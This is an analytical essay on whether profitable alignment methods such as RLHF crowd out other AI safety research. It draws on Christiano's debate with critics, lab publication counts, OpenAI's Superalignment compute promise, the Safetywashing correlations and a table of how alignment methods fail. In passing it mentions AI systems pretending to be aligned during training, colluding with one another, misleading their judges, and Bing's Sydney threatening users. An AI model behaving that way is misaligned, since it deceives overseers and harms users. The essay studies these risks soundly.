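Companies adopted frameworks before anyone had compared them with other designs. A fair comparison would have been difficult, because catastrophes are rare and nobody can count the ones that a policy prevented. Merit may explain why Anthropic and OpenAI took up the idea early, since it addressed the real problem of what to do with a dangerous model, but the Seoul promise better explains why most of the later companies did.

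A company can easily rewrite its framework, as Anthropic's nine versions show, but large developers in California must now have one. Lock-in is stronger for how strict the frameworks are, because each company may lose business if it tightens its thresholds alone, even if all of them would be safer with tighter ones.

Some of the weaknesses were avoidable, since companies already knew how to appoint a risk officer or arrange an internal audit, and at least one competitor had gone much further than most of them. Companies are harder to blame for the lack of common thresholds, because even researchers who tried to write such thresholds in 2026 could not find enough evidence to set them for biological weapons. A coordinated pause might have been better than separate promises, but nobody had shown that rivals would keep to it or that competition authorities would allow it.

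## Whether commercially useful alignment methods crowd out other safety research

A company that tightens its safety framework alone may lose business, whereas one that trains its models on human preferences gets a more popular product. That sounds like good news, because companies will readily do safety work that pays. Some researchers have drawn the opposite conclusion. They argue that a profitable alignment method can make AI less safe overall by crowding out other research, which means attracting the people, money or computing power that the other research needs. The argument has three premises:

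1. The people, money and computing power available for safety research are limited.
2. Alignment methods that improve products attract a large share of them.
3. The research that loses out matters more for the safety of advanced systems.

If all three premises hold, a method can work as its inventors intended and still leave the world less prepared for more capable AI. But the first premise must mean that the total resources for safety research are fixed, or nearly so. If a profitable method brings in engineers who would otherwise have worked on advertising, other safety research may lose nothing.

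### Methods that pay for themselves

The alignment tax that OpenAI reduced in InstructGPT was a loss of other abilities, but a developer can also pay in money or time. Some of the cost may come back if customers prefer the safer model, so a company will look at the net figure:

net tax = cost of the method − value it adds to the product

Suppose two methods each cost a company 3 units. One makes the model more pleasant to use and brings in 5 units of business, so its net tax is −2. The other makes the model less likely to deceive its developers, which few customers would notice, and brings in 1 unit, so its net tax is 2. A company that cares only about profit will adopt the first method and reject the second. A company would adopt both only if it valued the extra safety at more than 2 units.

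RLHF cost OpenAI little compared with training GPT-3, and labellers strongly preferred the result. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) point out that companies want helpful models that don't insult people, whether or not they worry about catastrophes. The wide use of RLHF is therefore no evidence that companies will pay for safety. Dung and Mai also imagine a far more demanding safety measure, a rule that nobody may build anything more capable than the AI of 2010. This would be safe if everyone obeyed it, but developers would have to give up so much that many wouldn't.

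An alignment method with no net disadvantage to the companies that use it will spread without help from people who care about safety. If so, it isn't obvious that safety researchers should spend their time developing it.

### Christiano's defence

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper on human preferences, answered this objection in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), published in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out. He argued that simple methods had to come first. Since 2015 he had expected human judges to struggle with difficult tasks, and he was already interested in remedies such as amplification. But before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in how it might fail later. He also argued that debate and amplification require a model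 to learn from an expensive judge, so nobody could build them before making RLHF work.

He also thought others would have developed RLHF anyway, since more people would have had a reason to invent it as it became more valuable. He believed it had made little difference to companies' revenue because imitating good examples worked nearly as well. He guessed that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. Holding back useful methods could backfire, he argued, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then increase spending more suddenly.

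These arguments are in some tension. If RLHF was inevitable, safety researchers did little harm by developing it early, but they could also have left it to product teams and studied the problems it wouldn't solve. Christiano replied that an early start left more time for the next step, though he conceded in the post's comments that this step had been slow to arrive. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working with a medium-sized version of GPT-3, and was wrong by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers therefore had the basic method for years before they could build much on it.

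### The critics' replies

In the discussion of Christiano's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that RLHF was the main reason for ChatGPT's success. He thought ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and added roughly $10 billion to investment in AI. He also doubted that RLHF was inevitable, saying that only Anthropic had built a similar system and that many of its staff came from OpenAI. But DeepMind had described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, in September 2022. Sparrow is weak evidence of independent discovery, though, because its researchers included Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's early work on RLHF for language models.

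Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought a version trained only on good example conversations would have had much the same effect. The evidence is mixed. OpenAI had released one GPT-3.5 model trained to imitate highly rated answers and another trained with RLHF, and Christiano saw only modest differences between them. Another commenter found ChatGPT clearly better at conversation than the model trained to imitate answers. In the InstructGPT tests, RLHF also had a bigger advantage over training on demonstrations than "nearly as well" suggests.

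In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat called itself Sydney and threatened users. Habryka took this as a sign that companies couldn't sell a chatbot trained without RLHF. However, he was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained Bing Chat, and others blamed poor training data. One commenter suggested that RLHF does more to prevent bad answers than to improve good ones. If so, RLHF would be commercially important, because newspapers report a chatbot's worst answers.

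Habryka and Christiano ended up closer to agreement than they began. Habryka estimated total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, and Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have added 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano guessed that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later without ChatGPT's release, while Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks. Habryka also worried about the number of companies in the race, which an estimate in weeks doesn't capture.

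Other critics argued that RLHF hides deeper problems, because it removes visibly bad behaviour but leaves behaviour that only looks good. Christiano answered that researchers can still train models without it, and that RLHF gives them realistic examples of models misleading their judges, such as the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. This is a good answer for research but less reassuring about companies, which have little commercial reason to look for faults that neither they nor their customers can see.

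### When a growing field gains or loses

An invented example shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose 100 researchers work on AI safety. A product-relevant method doubles the field to 200, and all the newcomers work on that method. It also draws 20 people away from other safety work. The method has gained 120 researchers and the other work has lost 20. Let v be what one researcher on the method adds to the safety of advanced systems, and w what one researcher on other work adds. The overall change is

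120v − 20w

This is a gain if w is less than six times v, and a loss if it is more. The growth can therefore be good even if RLHF contributes only modestly to the safety of advanced systems, but not if it contributes almost nothing.

The threshold changes if product teams would have hired the 100 newcomers for the same work anyway. Then the method's only effect on the field is to move 20 people from other safety work, and the change is 20v − 20w, a loss whenever w is larger than v. So if Christiano is right that RLHF was inevitable, he bears less responsibility for speeding up AI, but crowding out becomes a more serious worry. On the other hand, if 20 of the newcomers later move to other safety work, that work returns to its original size, and the field has gained 100 people on the method without losing any from other safety work.

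The same example can include the speed-up. Suppose dangerous systems would otherwise arrive in ten years, or 520 weeks. If they arrived four weeks sooner, the field's 200 researchers would lose about 0.8 per cent of their remaining time, equivalent to losing one or two researchers. Sixteen weeks would be equivalent to losing about six. Either loss is small compared with the gain of 100 newcomers, unless those newcomers would have joined anyway.

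### What the laboratories publish

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers by topic to find out which kinds of safety research companies favour. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published the papers between January 2022 and July 2024. Delaney, Guest and Williams also considered whether each topic would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations or make its products more useful. The last column summarises their views on whether each topic would make products more useful.

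| Topic | Papers | Would it make products more useful? |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Yes, directly |
| Interpretability (explaining a model's internal workings) | 19 | Indirectly |
| Robustness to unusual inputs and attacks | 10 | Yes, for high-stakes uses |
| Tests for dangerous properties | 9 | Perhaps, through lessons about raising ability |
| Power-seeking | 3 | No, some remedies would limit products |
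| Honesty | 3 | Yes |
| Safety by design (new kinds of AI that are easier to prove safe) | 2 | Unlikely in the near future |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Little |
| Model organisms (models deliberately given a fault for study) | 1 | No |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | Yes, as agents spread |
| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | 0 | Little |

Human feedback accounts for 39 per cent of the papers, as the second premise would predict, but other areas fit the premise less well. Honesty would be very valuable to companies but had only three papers, while interpretability had 19 despite its indirect benefits. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues thought its history and values might explain them better than commercial incentives do. The count also leaves out unpublished work, which probably includes a good deal on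 robustness, since publishing a defence can help attackers.

Later counts suggest that companies kept similar priorities. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that 255 of 1,272 corporate papers on generative AI up to March 2025 (20 per cent) concerned safety and reliability, compared with 14 per cent of academic papers. The corporate work concentrated on alignment and testing, with very little on agents or risks that appear after release.

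None of these figures shows that one topic took researchers from another, and safety research as a whole was growing fast. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, or from roughly 35 papers to 1,290. *Brainrot* (2026), which defines safety more broadly and covers fewer conferences, found about 600 papers in 2022 and over 2,000 in 2025.

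Agent foundations, the mathematical study of concepts such as agency and goals, can appear to have been crowded out because it stayed about the same size while the rest of the field grew. Its share of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's collection fell from 17.6 per cent in 2020 to 0.6 per cent in 2025, but this works out at about six papers in 2020 and eight in 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, its best-known supporter, did move away from the topic, but because it had become pessimistic about getting results in time. Conference papers are also a poor measure of this subject because its researchers often publish elsewhere.

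Companies' interests can also change. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to remain uninterested in model organisms, but Anthropic has since published several studies of models trained to have hidden faults. They thought companies might take up control research if outsiders showed it was promising. OpenAI moved toward control when it monitored GPT-6 Astra, because a misbehaving model could now do serious damage. Research with no commercial use in 2024 may become useful once models are dangerous enough, although by then there may be little time to do it well.

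### OpenAI's promise of computing power

Computing power is harder to expand quickly than a research field, because a chip that is serving customers can't run an experiment. In July 2023, OpenAI created the Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI much more capable than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", but disbanded the team less than a year later.

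Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team of about 25 led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever never received anything close to that share. About six unnamed sources told him that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more processors. The team did publish a paper on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

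The promise was vague from the start. According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team whether it meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or very little until the last year. It also applied only to the computing power OpenAI had already secured in 2023. If a company starts with 100 units of computing power and doubles its supply every year, it could keep such a promise by giving the team 5 units a year for four years. The team's share of the total would still fall from 5 per cent in the first year to about 0.6 per cent in the fourth.

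This is good evidence that safety research had to compete for computing power and lost. It is weaker evidence for the crowding-out argument, because the team seems to have lost computing power to products and general research, and nobody has shown that commercially useful alignment work took the team's share. Company politics may also have mattered. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and five sources said the shortage got worse after Altman returned, though another said it had existed from the beginning.

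OpenAI's response fits the second premise better. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said they wanted rigorous testing and a "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean more emphasis on testing models in development than on theoretical work for future ones. Such testing is valuable, but it also helps a company release its next product. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* argues that competition leads laboratories to see even this work as friction, since a test can delay a release. The paper has no data, however, on how laboratories divide their resources.

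### Money from outside the companies

Governments and charities can pay for work that companies neglect. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has committed £59 million to AI with mathematical safety guarantees, according to Delaney and colleagues. In February 2025 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical safety research. That June, Yoshua Bengio started a non-profit, LawZero, with about $30 million in donations to develop his Scientist AI. The UK's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025, and it grew to about £27 million early in 2026, partly with money from OpenAI.

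These sums could change how many researchers work on safety questions with less commercial value. If a researcher costs $300,000 a year, $30 million pays for 100 researchers for a year. By comparison, Delaney's team found fewer than 100 papers at three companies over two and a half years. The same money is much less useful for experiments that require training a very large model. Outside funding therefore weakens the first premise for theory and small experiments, but not for research that needs as much computing power as a leading product.

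### Whether "alignment" tests measure safety

If a safety property improves whenever companies build better models, safety researchers may be wasting effort on it. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for such properties by comparing safety tests with general ability. They took 26 chat models and their scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. A statistical method, principal component analysis, combined these scores into the single number that best captured the differences between models. The researchers then checked whether models with a higher number also ranked higher on each safety test, using Spearman's correlation:

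correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on ability and 2, 1, 3, 4 and 5 on a safety test. Two models' ranks differ by one, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the rank correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90 per cent. A correlation of 100 per cent would mean the two orders are the same, and −100 per cent would mean one is the reverse of the other. In the results below, a higher safety score always means safer behaviour.

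| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | The model avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | A model judge likes its conversation | 79% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users prefer its answers | 62% |
| Calibration error | Its confidence matches its accuracy | 20% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists attempts to bypass its safeguards | −31% |
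| Sycophancy | It doesn't repeat the user's opinions | −67% |
| Biosecurity questions | It lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −88% |

The general ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another, and the safety tests at the top of the table correlated with general ability about as strongly. Around half of the safety tests followed this pattern. A company could therefore train a larger model, score higher on human preferences and announce progress on alignment. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They blame companies' desire to look responsible, researchers' need for grants and a habit of counting anything by a well-known safety team as safety work. Safetywashing could crowd out other safety research if money meant for safety went to ordinary product research, even if no researcher changed subjects.

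The study provides better evidence about safety tests than about alignment methods. Companies that build more capable models may also spend more on preference training, which would produce a high correlation with capability even if the training made models safer. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena mostly measure helpfulness, so they can't show whether RLHF reduces risks. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and companies have worked on sycophancy since then. Ren and colleagues also call alignment theory counterproductive as a guide to research, but their correlations alone can't establish that.

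Their advice is still useful for judging the third premise. They recommend working on problems that will remain, or get worse, as models improve. By that standard, improving jailbreak resistance deserved more effort in 2024 than raising conversation scores.

### Methods that fail together

Developers often defend their safety work by saying they use several methods, so one will catch what another misses. How much this helps depends on whether the methods fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three methods has a 10 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1 per cent of the time. If half of each method's failures come from a cause that defeats all three, they fail together about 5 per cent of the time.

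Dung and Mai compared seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might make them fail. One was unwillingness to accept the safety tax. The other six were AI ability that is very high or suddenly increases, a model that pretends to be aligned early in training, collusion between AI systems, narrow training that causes widespread bad behaviour, tasks that are as hard to check as to do, and good behaviour that doesn't carry over to new situations.

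| Method | Likely tax | Other conditions that could defeat it, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Low | 5 |
| Feedback from AI judges | Low | 6 |
| A weaker model supervising a stronger one | Low | 6 |
| Debate | Unclear | 5 |
| Representation engineering (adjusting a model's internal activations) | Low | 2 |
| Amplification | High | 1 |
| Scientist AI | High | 0, with 2 unclear |

The three methods based on feedback or supervision share five weaknesses, because they all add a judge to the same basic training process. A company that combines them has fewer independent protections than it appears to. Adding another method of the same type therefore helps less than adding one that fails for different reasons, even if that one is less reliable by itself, which supports the third premise. The overlap also makes OpenAI's treatment of the Superalignment team harder to assess, because the team's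 best-known paper was about one of these three methods.

However, the table comes from theoretical analysis, and Dung and Mai call their conclusions tentative. Amplification and Scientist AI may look safer partly because nobody has trained a leading model with either and found its practical faults. The table also lists amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, although Dung and Mai write in the text that it may be prone to both. Representation engineering is an exception to the general pattern because it has a low alignment tax and few listed weaknesses, so a method can add a different kind of protection without a high tax. Dung and Mai suggest combining it with debate, and using public money to develop expensive methods that companies are unlikely to develop themselves.

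### AI systems as safety researchers

The shortage of people would matter less if AI systems could do alignment research themselves. OpenAI staff had already used GPT-4 to explain what individual neurons in GPT-2 do when the company gave its Superalignment team the goal of building an automated alignment researcher. In 2024 Delaney and colleagues thought most research was still a long way from being automated. That judgement is out of date because AI systems have since become far better at programming and running experiments, but people still have to decide whether to trust the results.

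Automation could speed up product-relevant research most and leave neglected subjects further behind, even if no researchers moved from one to the other, because the gain depends on how long the results take to check. If an AI system does a project that would take a researcher five days, and checking it takes one day, each researcher can complete five times as many projects. If checking takes four days, each can complete only 25% more. Checking is quickest when there is a clear score, such as a higher rating from a reward model or fewer successful jailbreaks. It is much slower when researchers must judge whether a definition of deception is the right one, or whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test.

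Automating safety research would increase the demand for computing power, since automated researchers would run on chips that companies could otherwise use to serve customers. Delaney and colleagues note that companies are especially well placed to automate this work because they can use their best models before release. Universities and charities, which are more likely to study subjects with no commercial use, would have to wait for those models and pay to run them.
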